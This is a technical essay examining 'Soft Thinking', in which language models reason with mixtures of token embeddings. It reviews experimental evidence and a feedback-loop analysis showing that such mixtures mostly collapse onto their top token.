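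The formula also gives every chain the same length, $m$, but real chains differ in length and reach comparable steps at different times. In the paper's ordinary solution to 43 × 34, the model multiplies by 30 first, using 43 × 3 = 129 as an intermediate step. In the Soft Thinking transcript, it multiplies by 4 first, with no such intermediate step. After fifty tokens, one chain may be halfway through a multiplication while another is adding up its results. A mixture that represented both faithfully would have to combine words from unrelated parts of the two chains.

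### Inputs that training never covered

The derivation treats $p(y \mid x, c_1)$ as a conditional probability of the same kind as $p(y \mid x, t_1)$. But training on text evaluates the network only at token embeddings, so its outputs at points between them are a by-product. In the example with A at −1 and B at +1, a network with log-odds $4|u| - 2$ and one with constant log-odds of 2 agree at both tokens, so no amount of text could distinguish them. Yet at the midpoint, the first gives the right answer 12% of the time and the second 88%.

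Zhang and colleagues recommend that future work train models on concept tokens, but their derivation has no term for this mismatch. The mismatch remains even though concept tokens lie in the convex hull of the embeddings. Unweighted averages also lie in the hull, and they failed. Zheng and colleagues concede that models don't interpret all points in the hull equally well. Readable text from a run with concept tokens isn't strong evidence for the premise, because most concept tokens are very close to a single ordinary token.

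Another difficulty is that with a large vocabulary, some different mixtures inevitably produce the same point. With the earlier tokens A, B, C and D at (0, 0), (10, 0), (0, 10) and (10, 10), half A and half D gives (5, 5), and so does half B and half C. If A and D always lead to the right answer and B and C never do, the sums over paths are 100% and 0%, but the model receives the same input in both cases. This is probably a minor problem for Soft Thinking in practice, because it mixes at most 30 tokens at a time in a space of several thousand dimensions, where two such small groups are very unlikely to produce exactly the same point.

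### What an exact sum would achieve

Suppose all these premises held and a soft run computed $p(y \mid x)$ exactly. That number is the probability that ordinary sampling gives the answer $y$. A single sampled chain does discard the probability of all other paths, as Zhang and colleagues object, but over many runs each path appears in proportion to its probability. An answer drawn from the exact sum would therefore be right as often as the answer from one sampled chain. If 40% of a model's chains end in the right answer, both methods succeed 40% of the time.

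Accuracy improves only with a further step, such as choosing the most probable answer. Doing so would solve this problem every time, but on a problem where the right answer has a 30% probability and one wrong answer has 45%, it would lower the success rate from 30% to zero. Across a benchmark, it helps if the right answer is usually the most probable one.

Soft Thinking doesn't apply this rule, but it does sample its answer at temperature 0.6, which could have a similar but weaker effect. If the reasoning phase left the model with the 40/25/20/15 split for a one-token answer, temperature 0.6 would raise the right answer's probability from 40% to 51%. In ordinary chain of thought, the temperature makes less difference to the answer because the written reasoning has usually settled it already. The many-paths argument could be tested directly, though Zhang's team did not do so. If it is right,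 the model should often be unsure of its answer after a soft run, and its probabilities should match how often each answer appears across many sampled chains.

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, reaches the same goal without any assumptions about mixtures. The model samples several complete chains and returns the most common final answer. Each answer's share of the votes estimates $p(y \mid x)$, and the estimate improves with more chains. If there are two possible answers and a single chain is right 60% of the time, a vote among 15 chains is right 79% of the time. If a single chain is right only 40% of the time, the vote lowers that to 21%. Each chain still commits to one token at a time, as *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes, and the exploration comes from having several chains. Because every chain is complete, "4" is always paired with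 "30". *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) analyzes hidden-state methods theoretically and finds that latent reasoning allows more efficient parallel computation, while random decoding lets chain of thought do approximate counting and sampling. Estimating a sum over chains is a task of the second kind.

Zheng and colleagues' results for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, are inconsistent with the idea that a single soft run contains the whole sum over reasoning paths. If it did, and the model then picked the most likely answer, one run would give the benefit of voting with a small fraction of the computation, since 16 chains take about 16 times as much as one.

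| Method, without further training | One run | Vote among 16 | Vote among 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled tokens | 58.1% | 73.1% | 75.4% |
| Soft tokens with random noise | 56.3% | 72.6% | 73.0% |

Voting raises the score by about 15 points with sampled tokens and 16 with soft tokens. If each soft run already combined many paths as voting does, voting would have added much less to the soft-token score. The comparison covers only a small model and mixtures with noise in their weights. Voting would be of little use with plain concept tokens anyway, because deterministic reasoning produces the same run each time (*Multiplex Thinking*, 2026).

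### Forced and learned superposition

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues distinguish two ways a model might hold several candidates at once. Forced superposition comes from averaging token embeddings before they enter the network. Learned superposition develops when a model trains with continuous reasoning steps on a task where exploring several paths in parallel helps. Soft Thinking relies entirely on forced superposition, and its derivation requires later layers to preserve the superposition in the input.

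Evidence about forced superposition should come from comparing a model's prediction after a mixture with its predictions after each token alone. Suppose the model gives X a 90% probability and Y 10% after token A, and the reverse after token B. If it preserves a mixture of 0.6 A and 0.4 B, it should give X 58% and Y 42%. If the mixture collapses, the prediction will stay near 90% and 10%, as though A had been the only input. Wu and colleagues found that the prediction after a mixture nearly matches the prediction after its top token alone, which counts as evidence of collapse.

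Rizvi-Martel's team looked for two other signs that a mixture is preserved: higher entropy in the middle layers than an ordinary token produces, and a noticeable change in the hidden states when the mixture is replaced with its top token. Higher entropy alone would not be enough, because a model that can't interpret its input may also spread its predictions widely. The replacement test can miss a preserved mixture, because when the top token already has 99% of the weight, replacing the mixture changes very little, however the network handles mixtures in general. The researchers therefore repeated their tests with equal weights on 3, 10 or 15 tokens.

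To test learned superposition, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories. In a typical puzzle, every dax is both a wug and a zug, every wug is a blicket, and Rex is a dax. The question is whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. If the model explores in parallel, its first reasoning step should give probability to both "wug" and "zug", with "blicket" taking over only later, and removing the reasoning steps should lower its accuracy. If "blicket" dominates from the start and removing the steps makes no difference, the model is using a shortcut rather than using those steps to search. They found signs of parallel exploration only in small models trained from scratch.

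The removal test matters because their definition of superposition is so broad that the final hidden state of any language model meets it whenever the next token is uncertain. Soft Thinking requires later computation to continue from several candidates. A probability spread over "wug" and "zug" is compatible with that but doesn't show that it happens.

Results on learned superposition don't establish the training-free argument. Theoretical work has shown that suitable networks can search in parallel. One example, from *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), is a two-layer network that finds routes through graphs. In *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning*, Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues train models to match the token distributions of several solutions at once. These results concern what a network can represent or learn, and they don't imply that a model trained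 only on ordinary text already searches in parallel when it receives a mixture.

### Alternative tokens and alternative strategies

Even a perfectly preserved mixture may contain nothing worth exploring. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues give the example of a mixture of "(" and "{", which reflects uncertainty about notation rather than about how to solve the problem. Many of the uncertain predictions they examined were split between prepositions or punctuation marks, and few between quantities or ideas that mattered to the solution. They suggest that useful parallel exploration would have to combine whole strategies.

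The sum over paths makes this objection more precise. A choice of token affects the answer only if $p(y \mid x, t_1)$ differs between the candidates. If "(" and "{" lead to each answer equally often, the average over both equals the value for either one, and following the top token loses nothing. Token entropy doesn't measure this difference. A model split evenly between "So" and "Thus" has an entropy of 0.69 nats, even if the same calculation follows both words. Conversely, a model may give "Let" a probability of 1 and then be equally likely to set up the problem in either of two ways. The entropy at "Let" is zero, and the mixture at that step doesn't reflect the later choice.

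Some tokens do mark a choice between reasoning paths, such as the choice between "4" and "30", although both orders give the same product. Zheng and colleagues report a more striking case from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning with soft tokens. While solving a word problem, the model produced a mixture in which "No" and "Yeah" were the two largest components. They found no similar mixture in the model's outputs from before this training on all 1,319 GSM8K problems, and they interpret the "No"/"Yeah" mixture as a sign that the trained model was keeping several reasoning paths open.

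One mixture is weak evidence for that interpretation. The weights include random noise, so the two words may have similar weights partly by chance. Reasoning models also use words like these loosely, and "No" and "Yeah" can both be followed by "that's right". A better test would be to make the model continue from each word separately, many times, and compare the final answers. If the answers differed, the mixture would at least have contained a real choice between lines of reasoning. Finding out whether the model pursued both would still require measurements inside the network.

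## What pretrained models do with a mixture, measured inside the network

Wu and colleagues took such measurements on QwQ-32B after noticing a pattern in its mixtures. In one run, the model began its reasoning on an AIME problem with "Okay," and then gave "so" a probability of 56% and "let" 44%. Given this mixture, it predicted "I" with a probability of 90.1% and "there" with 5.8%. Both words fit after "Okay, so" but not after "Okay, let". The usual continuations of "let", "me" and "'s", each got less than one in a million. If the model had averaged the two continuations, "me" and "'s" would together have had a probability of nearly 44%.

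The temperature of 0.6 may exaggerate the effect, since it shrinks small probabilities. Even if the published values include that adjustment, removing it would leave "me" more than 3,000 times less likely than "I". From steps like this one, Wu's team hypothesized that language models are "single-threaded", meaning that the largest component of a soft token dominates the next prediction and the other paths usually end one step later.

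### Comparing predictions after the mixture and after each token

To test the hypothesis, Wu and colleagues ran Soft Thinking on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025 and collected the model's distributions from nearly a million reasoning steps. At steps they identified as soft, they ran the network three times, once on the whole mixture, once on the top token alone, and once on the second most probable token alone. They compared the next-token predictions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which has a maximum of 0.69 nats. The prediction after the mixture was nearly identical to the prediction after the top token, with divergences concentrated around zero. Its divergence from the prediction after the second token was often close to the maximum.

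A preserved mixture would give different values, which we can calculate for two tokens that lead to entirely different next words.

| Weights | Outcome | Divergence from top-token prediction | Divergence from second-token prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | Preserved | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | Collapsed | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.955 and 0.045 | Preserved | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 0.955 and 0.045 | Collapsed | 0 | 0.69 |

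The two outcomes are easy to tell apart when the weights are balanced, but look almost the same when the weights are 0.955 and 0.045. Most reasoning steps are at least this lopsided, so the useful evidence comes from the minority with balanced weights. Wu's team plotted the divergences against entropy, which separates these steps from the rest, but they don't give average divergences for different levels of entropy. Steps where both tokens lead to the same next word provide no evidence, because both divergences are close to zero whatever the network does with the mixture.

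### Following two candidates through the layers

Wu and colleagues also built balanced mixtures by hand. They chose branching points, where the top two tokens led to clearly different predictions, and weighted those tokens 0.6 and 0.4. They then followed both candidates through the network with the logit lens, which turns an intermediate layer's hidden state into a provisional next-token distribution. At each layer, they took the five highest-ranked tokens after each candidate alone and measured how many of them appeared among the ten highest-ranked tokens after the mixture. The top ten has room for both lists of five, so a mixture that preserved both candidates could contain both lists in full.

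Both overlaps rose during the first two or three layers. The top token's overlap then climbed steadily to 1.0, while the second token's declined but stayed above zero because the two lists share some tokens. If they share one token in five, for example, the second token's overlap is still 0.2 after a complete collapse.

Wu's team concludes that the model first processes both paths in parallel and that later layers prune one of them. The evidence for pruning is stronger than that for the parallel phase. The average of two embeddings resembles both of them before the network has done any reasoning, so an early overlap may simply mean that the first layers have not changed the input much. The logit lens is also less reliable in early layers, whose hidden states differ most from the final ones.

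The experiment doesn't show why the top token wins. It had the larger weight, but the model also assigned it a higher probability in that context. Giving the larger weight to the second most probable token would separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report this test.

### The Greedy Pitfall

If the top token determines the next prediction, the next mixture contains only words that fit that token, and its own top token determines the mixture after that. In the example above, "I" and "there" both continue "Okay, so", and no later mixture contains a line of reasoning that began with "Okay, let". The run becomes a single chain of top tokens with side branches one token long. Wu and colleagues call this the Greedy Pitfall because greedy decoding follows the same kind of chain.

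They checked for it over longer stretches by joining the top tokens of each Soft Thinking run into a text and comparing it with a greedy chain of thought. They used ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and compares its length with the lengths of the texts. For example, "so I need to solve this problem" has seven words, "so I have to solve this" has six, and they share five in order, so the score is 0.77 when both lengths count equally.

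Any two solutions to the same problem share many words, so Wu's team also measured how much ordinary sampled chains overlap with the greedy one. Over the first 32 to 1,024 tokens, Soft Thinking's overlap with the greedy text was significantly higher than sampling's. This supports the Greedy Pitfall for the beginning of a solution. QwQ-32B's solutions on AIME 2024 average around 13,000 tokens, so the comparison covers less than a tenth of a typical run.

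Wu and colleagues also use the Greedy Pitfall to explain Soft Thinking's lower accuracy, citing earlier research which found that the most probable text tends to be generic and repetitive. This explanation fits the two models in their study that lost accuracy under greedy decoding, but not QwQ-32B, the only model they probed internally. On QwQ-32B, greedy decoding did as well as sampling while Soft Thinking did worse, so similarity to greedy decoding can't explain the loss. The unfamiliar inputs may be responsible, or the difference may partly be chance.

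### Independent tests on other models

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested Soft Thinking on QwQ-32B, Qwen2-1.5B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B. In their first experiment, the model solved each problem once with Soft Thinking and once with greedy discrete chain of thought. Every 50 steps, they applied the logit lens at five evenly spaced layers and calculated the entropy of each resulting distribution. A preserved mixture would be expected to add entropy under Soft Thinking, but on QwQ-32B the entropy curves for the two methods were almost identical. Both were high in the early and middle layers and fell to nearly zero at the last layer.

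Matching averages are weak evidence here, since most soft tokens are close to ordinary tokens and the two runs could contain different text. The researchers therefore ran a more controlled test. Every 50 steps of a Soft Thinking run, they computed the current step twice, once with the soft token and once with its top token. Everything before that step, including the earlier soft tokens, stayed the same.

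The replacement made little difference. On QwQ-32B, the KL divergence between the two logit-lens distributions was at most about 0.1 nats at any layer and dropped to around 0.0001 in the middle of the network. The cosine similarity between the hidden states, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, averaged 0.996 (an angle of about five degrees). For Qwen2-1.5B, it averaged 0.998.

The researchers don't report the cosine similarity between hidden states after two unrelated tokens. Hidden states in language models often point in similar directions because a few very large coordinates dominate them, so 0.996 may be less remarkable than it looks. The researchers also stopped each run after 2,048 tokens, about half the length of an average QwQ-32B solution on MATH500 and less than a sixth of the average on AIME 2024.

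According to the paper's captions, its main curves cover all 500 problems of MATH500, but according to the appendix, they cover only five selected problems. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also report results for the full sets, which agree with the main curves. In the 80-layer Llama model, the KL divergence stays close to zero from layer 20 onward.

### Averages and undecided steps

QwQ-32B's average entropy of 0.18 nats is equivalent to a split of about 95.5% to 4.5%, but not every mixture is split this way. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues give a spread of ±0.34, almost twice the average. If this is a standard deviation over steps, the distribution must be very uneven. For example, the reported values would fit if 78% of steps had no uncertainty and 22% had an entropy of 0.82 nats, a little more than that of an even two-way split. The real distribution is surely less tidy, but a substantial minority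 of steps could be undecided, and the average describes them poorly.

The same reasoning applies to the cosine similarity, which averaged 0.996 with a spread of ±0.025. We would get these figures if 97.5% of the measurements were exactly 1 and the other 2.5% were 0.84. The summary figures are therefore compatible with the rest of the mixture having mattered considerably at a few steps.

The tests with balanced weights address this objection better than the averages do. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the second token always had a large share, and its continuation still faded. The plot of divergence against entropy also helps, because it shows high-entropy steps separately. Both results come from QwQ-32B.

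Rizvi-Martel and colleagues report that even when the mixed tokens had equal weights, the hidden states of QwQ-32B and Qwen2-1.5B became almost the same in the middle layers as when the input was the top token alone. If that is right, the network must identify the top token from the context, because equal weights do not single it out. The context contains this information because the computation at the previous position had already ranked that token highest.

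However, accuracy results contradict the idea that the model follows only the top token under equal weights. If it did, it would do about as well as greedy decoding, but QwQ-32B failed almost completely on AIME 2024 when Zhang's team gave it unweighted averages of five tokens. Rizvi-Martel's team found a smaller effect on MATH500, where equal weights on three tokens lowered accuracy by about three points and made the model's solutions a third longer. The extra tokens seem to have disrupted the reasoning rather than added useful alternatives. A measurement that finds almost no difference in the middle layers therefore misses something important.

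### What the logit lens can miss

A hidden state can contain information that doesn't affect its logit-lens distribution, such as the fact that another approach was possible. The middle layers are a particular problem because their logit-lens distributions have high entropy after any input, and two nearly flat distributions have a small KL divergence even when they come from different hidden states.

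The results of Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that this happened. The KL divergence between the soft token and its replacement was very small in the middle layers but larger again at the last layer. The later layers compute their output from the current hidden state and the cached context, which was the same in both passes, so identical hidden states in the middle layers would have produced identical final predictions. Some difference between the mixture and its top token must have passed through the middle layers in a form that the logit lens barely registered.

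Tests that don't use the logit lens avoid this problem. Wu and colleagues compare the model's actual next-token predictions, which reflect anything in the hidden state that influences the next token, whatever form it takes. Backour compares hidden states without converting them into tokens and also finds that pretrained models distort mixtures, although smaller models keep more of them than larger ones.

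Neither approach rules out a delayed effect. A minor component could have no influence on the next token but remain in the key-value cache, where later steps might use it. Rizvi-Martel's replacement test can't detect this for earlier mixtures. Both of its passes use the same cache of earlier soft tokens, so any influence from them cancels out. Backour's test is closer to what is needed, because it asks the model a question about a mixture that appears earlier in the prompt. When the mixture gave 50% weight to a word for something red and 25% each to words for something green and something blue, the model answered "red" with 99.5% probability. This makes it less likely that the cache preserves alternatives in usable form, at least over a short prompt. A direct test on reasoning would replace one mixture with its top token, let both versions continue for several hundred steps and compare the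 outcomes.

### Runs that leave the greedy path

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the Greedy Pitfall is a tendency with exceptions. In some of their measurements, the prediction after the mixture differs noticeably from the prediction after the top token. The overlap between Soft Thinking and greedy decoding also declines as the text gets longer. Neither method samples randomly, so the possible causes of this decline are the minor components of the mixtures and small rounding errors in the computation.

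Even rare departures of this kind can change most runs. Suppose the minor components change which token ranks first at one step in 500, so the top token decides the outcome 99.8% of the time. After 1,024 steps, only about 13% of runs would still match the greedy text exactly. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, and the two solutions can diverge further even if every later mixture collapses completely.

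A model can also leave the greedy path without exploring several paths. If "need" and "have" are almost equally likely to come next, a small contribution from a minor component of an earlier mixture can change which one ranks first, and the model then follows a different single path. Wu's team sees these cases as evidence that soft tokens carry useful extra information, which greediness usually hides. Their measurements show that this information sometimes has an effect, but not that it helps. To test whether it helps, one could collect the steps at which the mixture and its top token lead to different choices, continue from both, and compare how often each continuation reaches the right answer.

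### Surviving alternatives in diffusion language models

The clearest recent evidence that minor candidates can influence a pretrained model without further training comes from a different type of model, the diffusion language model, which starts with a row of masked positions and fills in several at a time over repeated passes. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu, 2026) examines how four pretrained models, with their weights unchanged, behave when the positions still open contain soft tokens. Each soft token combines the embedding of the mask symbol with an average of the embeddings of the most probable candidates.

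In one of their examples, the model must fill two masked positions with either "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars". When it predicts the two words independently, the most likely pair is "Harry Wars". When it receives soft tokens in the two positions and predicts again, "Harry Potter" becomes the most likely pair. Information about the candidates in one position has affected the prediction in the other.

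Kawamura and colleagues then compared the models' predictions with two ways of combining the predictions for individual candidates. The additive combination is the weighted average that a perfectly preserved mixture should produce. The multiplicative combination averages the logarithms of the probabilities, which penalizes any word that one candidate makes very unlikely. For example, if the next-word probabilities are 69% for X, 1% for Y and 30% for Z after token A, and 1%, 69% and 30% after token B, an equally weighted additive combination gives X and Y 35% each and Z 30%. The multiplicative one gives Z about 64%, because Z is plausible after both tokens.

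| Model | Divergence from additive combination | Divergence from multiplicative combination |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 0.210 | 0.041 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 0.050 | 0.002 |
| LLaDA-2.0 mini | 0.220 | 0.084 |
| Dream | 0.057 | 0.012 |

All four models are closer to the multiplicative combination (the values are Jensen-Shannon divergences). Kawamura's team describes this behaviour as seeking agreement among the candidates. On this reading, minor candidates survive, but more as partial vetoes than as separate lines of reasoning. This helps the model choose words that belong together, but it differs from the averaging over paths that the argument for Soft Thinking requires. The comparison omits the prediction after the top candidate alone, so it doesn't directly measure how far the models are from collapse.

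These results probably don't carry over to QwQ-32B. Diffusion models learn to fill gaps in text where many other positions are also undecided, and the mask embedding in each soft token marks its position as open, so the model can revise its prediction there in later passes. QwQ-32B learned from text in which every earlier token was fixed, and it moves to the next position after each step. But the diffusion results show that a frozen network can use several candidates from a soft token, so averaging embeddings doesn't inevitably cause collapse.

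### Reading the top-token trace

In discrete chain of thought, the transcript contains exactly the tokens that the model received as input. Soft Thinking's transcript lists only the top token of each mixture, so it approximates the input, and internal measurements give some idea of how closely. At most steps, the top token has almost all the weight, and the model's next prediction is nearly the same as it would be after that token alone. At those steps, the transcript is almost as complete a record of the input as an ordinary chain of thought. Tests on QwQ-32B found no second line of reasoning alongside the printed one.

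The transcript is least informative when the top tokens have similar probabilities. It shows "so" whether the model gave that word 56% or 99%, and a reader can't tell that "let" was a serious alternative. If the next word fits the alternative better than the printed token, the reader may mistake the influence of an omitted component for a reasoning error. Recording all the tokens in each mixture, with their weights, would solve much of this problem. A mixture has at most 30 tokens in the standard configuration, so this would take little extra storage.

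Small unrecorded influences can also build up. If someone feeds the printed tokens back to the model as ordinary text, the cached vectors will differ slightly from the original run's at every step where the input was a mixture. After thousands of steps, the model may continue differently or reach another answer. The transcript would then record each token of the original run correctly but lack some of the information needed to explain its result.

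A fluent transcript doesn't prove that the top tokens determined the model's reasoning. If five tokens were weighted equally, the recorded top token would still be the model's most probable choice at each step, but that method solved almost none of the AIME problems. The evidence that the top tokens give a nearly complete trace applies to probability-weighted mixtures without noise, at the temperatures and filters tested.

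Replaying an individual transcript would check it more directly. The program would feed the printed tokens to the model as ordinary input and compare the prediction at each position with the one from the original run. Where the two agree, the printed text is enough to account for the model's next step. A large difference would suggest that the mixtures influenced the model in a way the transcript leaves out, and the recorded weights around that position could help identify that influence.

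## Why mixtures collapse onto one token

One explanation for collapse is that training on ordinary text may teach the network's layers to treat a mixture as a single token. Another is that the loop around the network, which turns each output into probabilities and builds the next input from them, can destroy a mixture even if the layers handle it perfectly.

### What pretraining changes

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues studied the effect of training on Pythia-1B, an open model with saved checkpoints from throughout its pretraining. They mixed several random vocabulary tokens with equal weights and used the logit lens to measure entropy at each layer. Most real soft tokens are already close to a single token before they enter the network, and equal weights avoid this problem. In the finished model, entropy fell sharply in the last layers, however many tokens the mixture contained. In a copy with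 random parameters, it stayed near its maximum throughout. Across the checkpoints, entropy at the final layer began near its maximum and gradually declined as the model trained on more text.

Rizvi-Martel's team concludes that next-token training rewards a model for committing to one token, so the model projects a mixture onto the nearest discrete interpretation. The contrast between trained and untrained models supports this less firmly than it seems to, because a network with random weights, or one early in training, makes vague predictions after any input, including an ordinary token. Learning to predict text makes a model's predictions more confident, which lowers entropy whatever the input.

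The experiment also doesn't compare the mixture's predictions with those after each token alone. If ten equally weighted tokens each led to a different next word with near certainty, a model that preserved the mixture would make a prediction with an entropy of about 2.3 nats (the natural logarithm of ten), while one that collapsed it onto a single token would make a prediction with almost none. Low entropy doesn't show which token determined the prediction, or whether any did, because a model could respond to an unfamiliar input with a confident prediction that suits none of the tokens in it.

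Another result in the same paper suggests that next-token training isn't the only cause. Small models trained first on written chains of thought and then on hidden-state steps still showed signs of parallel exploration.

### Measuring the distortion

Backour compares each mixture with its own two components, which avoids the problem of the missing baseline. Let $h(w)$ be the hidden state at some layer when the input gives weight $w$ to one token and $1-w$ to another. Then $h(1)$ and $h(0)$ are the states after each token alone, and the recovered mixture weight is

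$$\alpha(w) = \frac{\langle h(w)-h(0),\; h(1)-h(0)\rangle}{\lVert h(1)-h(0)\rVert^2}.$$

The formula gives the position of $h(w)$ along the line from one pure state to the other. Suppose the first token's pure state is (4, 0), the second's is (0, 0), and a mixture with $w = 0.7$ produces (3.6, 1). The recovered weight is 0.9, so the layers have moved a 70/30 mixture most of the way to the first token. The formula ignores distance from the line, so (3.6, 9) would also give 0.9. A good score therefore shows that the layers preserved the proportions, but not that the state otherwise resembles a blend of the two pure states.

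A score called CALIB summarizes the errors over many weights:

$$\text{CALIB} = 1 - \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_w\big[\,|\alpha(w)-w|\,\big].$$

The score is 1 when mixtures are perfectly preserved. The constant $Z$ is set so that the score is 0 for a hard threshold, which turns every mixture into whichever token has more than half the weight. If the tested weights are evenly spread, $Z$ is 0.25.

The benchmark contains 1,000 items in seven categories: colour, temperature, size, speed, hardness, weight and brightness. Each item has a question with an empty slot, two words to mix in the slot and two possible answers. In one item, the question is whether something is hot or cold, and the words to mix are "lava" and "fridge". Backour kept an item only if all four words were single tokens and the models gave the right answer at least 50% probability for each word on its own. For comparison with each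 model, he ran five untrained networks with the same architecture and different random weights.

| Model | Final-layer CALIB, trained | Final-layer CALIB, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.632 | 0.818 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.506 | 0.780 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.332 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.249 | 0.730 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.130 | 0.611 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.475 | 0.765 |
| Gemma-4-12B-it | 0.227 | 0.581 |
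| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.160 | 0.569 |

Untrained networks also distort mixtures, so some of the effect comes from the architecture, but training makes it much larger in every model. If the mixing weights are evenly spread, Qwen3.5-27B's score of 0.130 corresponds to an average error of about 0.22, close to the 0.25 that a hard threshold would produce. Its untrained counterpart has an error of about 0.10. Larger models do worse, which is a problem for soft thinking because its developers recommend it mainly for large models.

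The two contributions don't simply add up. After the first layer, the trained Qwen3.5-4B preserves mixtures better than its untrained counterparts (0.820 against 0.696), and it falls below them only in later layers. Gemma-4-E4B-it reaches its lowest score, 0.385, a quarter of the way through the network and then partly recovers. A low score alone could also mean that the network had pulled every mixture towards the middle. But Backour plots full response curves for two models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it, and in both the curves become more step-like with depth, as expected if mixtures collapse onto one token.

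The same effect appears in a model's answers. For a mixture that was only half red, the model gave "red" a probability of 99.5%, averaged over six sets of words, such as "blood", "grass" and "sky", and ten wordings of the question. When Backour tried 325 different three-way mixtures, nearly all produced an almost pure colour, with narrow boundaries between the three regions.

Wu's 60/40 mixtures didn't show whether the top token dominated because of its weight or its probability in context. Here the experimenter chose the weights, and the model had not ranked the words beforehand, so a larger weight alone can be enough to make a token dominate. The 99.5% figure somewhat overstates the problem, because the expected answer is one word about one thing, and "red" is a sensible answer about something mostly red. The hidden-state scores are better evidence because they don't depend on how a model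 interprets the question.

An earlier paper, *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), found a similar pattern without soft tokens. It moved gradually between the hidden states of two prompts after the first layer and measured how the output changed. In trained models, the output stayed nearly constant over large regions and changed abruptly at the boundaries. Randomly initialized models had no such regions, and the boundaries grew sharper with training and model size. The collapse of soft tokens may therefore be one example of how networks treat most intermediate states.

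### The softmax feedback loop

Suppose a network had none of these distortions and carried mixtures linearly all the way to its logits. An input with weight $w$ on token A and $1-w$ on token B would then give the logits $w z_A + (1-w) z_B$. The softmax exponentiates them, which turns the sum into a product:

$$q_w(y) \;\propto\; q_A(y)^{w}\, q_B(y)^{1-w}.$$

This is a geometric mixture of the two predictions. The argument for parallel reasoning depends on the arithmetic mixture, $w q_A(y) + (1-w) q_B(y)$. Kawamura's team found that predictions from diffusion language models were closer to the geometric mixture, as would be expected if those models process mixtures almost linearly up to the softmax.

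In soft thinking, the resulting probabilities become the next mixture weights, so any error enters the next step. Backour analyses this loop for a vocabulary of just two tokens. Let $w_t$ be the weight on A at step $t$, and let $u_t = 2w_t - 1$, which runs from −1 for pure B through 0 for an even split to +1 for pure A. After A alone, the model's log-odds for A over B at the next step are $\Delta_A$; after B alone, they are $\Delta_B$. With linear logits, the mixture gives the weighted average of the two. Substituting $w_t = (1+u_t)/2$ and collecting terms gives

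$$w_t\Delta_A + (1-w_t)\Delta_B = b + L u_t, \qquad L = \frac{\Delta_A-\Delta_B}{2}, \quad b = \frac{\Delta_A+\Delta_B}{2}.$$

The softmax converts log-odds $\ell$ into a probability of $1/(1+e^{-\ell})$ for A. Doubling that and subtracting 1 gives $\tanh(\ell/2)$, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and +1. The loop is therefore

$$u_{t+1} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{b + L u_t}{2}\right).$$

Backour calls $L$ the coupling. It measures how differently the two tokens affect what comes next. The field, $b$, is the preference for A or B that the two predictions share.

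When $b$ is zero, an even split stays even. Near an even split, $\tanh(x)$ is approximately $x$, so each step multiplies a small imbalance by $L/2$, which makes it grow if $L$ is above 2 and shrink if $L$ is below 2. At the threshold, $L = 2$, either token used alone as the input would have an 88% chance of being followed by itself.

A 55/45 split gives a starting imbalance of $u = 0.10$. With $L = 4$, the next value is $\tanh(2 \times 0.10) = 0.20$, and repeating the calculation gives 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94. With $L = 1$, the same starting imbalance roughly halves at every step. The table shows the weight on A.

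| Coupling | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L = 4$ | 55% | 60% | 69% | 82% | 93% | 97% |
| $L = 1$ | 55% | 52% | 51% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| $L = 1$ | 90% | 69% | 59% | 55% | 52% | 51% |

With the stronger coupling, the mixture loses its original proportions and settles at about 98/2. With the weaker one, both tokens remain, but after a few steps the mixture looks the same whether the model started out strongly preferring A or nearly undecided.

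The geometric average causes the amplification. If the model averaged probabilities instead, each step would multiply $u$ by $\tanh(L/2)$, which is always less than 1. With $L = 4$ the factor is 0.96, and after five steps a 55/45 split would still be about 54/46.

In real text the coupling changes from step to step, and Backour proves corresponding results for that case. If there is no field and the coupling never falls below some value above 2, the larger component keeps its lead, and the imbalance ends up at least as large as a constant coupling at that minimum would produce. If the coupling always stays below some value $L_{\max}$ under 2, the influence of the starting mixture is multiplied by at most $L_{\max}/2$ at each step. A persistent field can still keep the mixture uneven, but the imbalance ends up no larger than $b_{\max}/(2 - L_{\max})$, where $b_{\max}$ is the largest size the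 field reaches. With $L_{\max} = 1$ and a field of at most 0.2, every mixture ends up no more uneven than 60/40.

### Couplings in real models

To see which side of the threshold real models are on, Backour followed pairs of branches through Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it for 50 steps on each of the 1,000 items. At every step, the model predicted the next token after each component separately, and the most probable token on each branch became the new component. The program then averaged the two sets of logits, applied the softmax and used the relative probabilities of the two new tokens as the next weights. This makes the path of the mixture linear by construction, so only the softmax can distort it.

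In both models, the coupling was mostly above 2 and the field was much smaller. Mixtures that started just on either side of an even split soon moved to opposite branches. These are medians over all items, so they describe a typical rollout, and the mixture may have faded instead in many individual ones.

Backour then varied the coupling by dividing the logits by a temperature, which divides $L$ by the same number. Two mixtures that started at 75/25 and 25/75 separated when the adjusted coupling was well above 2 and merged when it was well below, with the change occurring around 2, as predicted. Backour applied the equation to couplings already measured and did not rerun the models with altered feedback. The test therefore shows that the threshold holds when couplings vary as they do in real text, but not that a model fed softened mixtures would behave this way.

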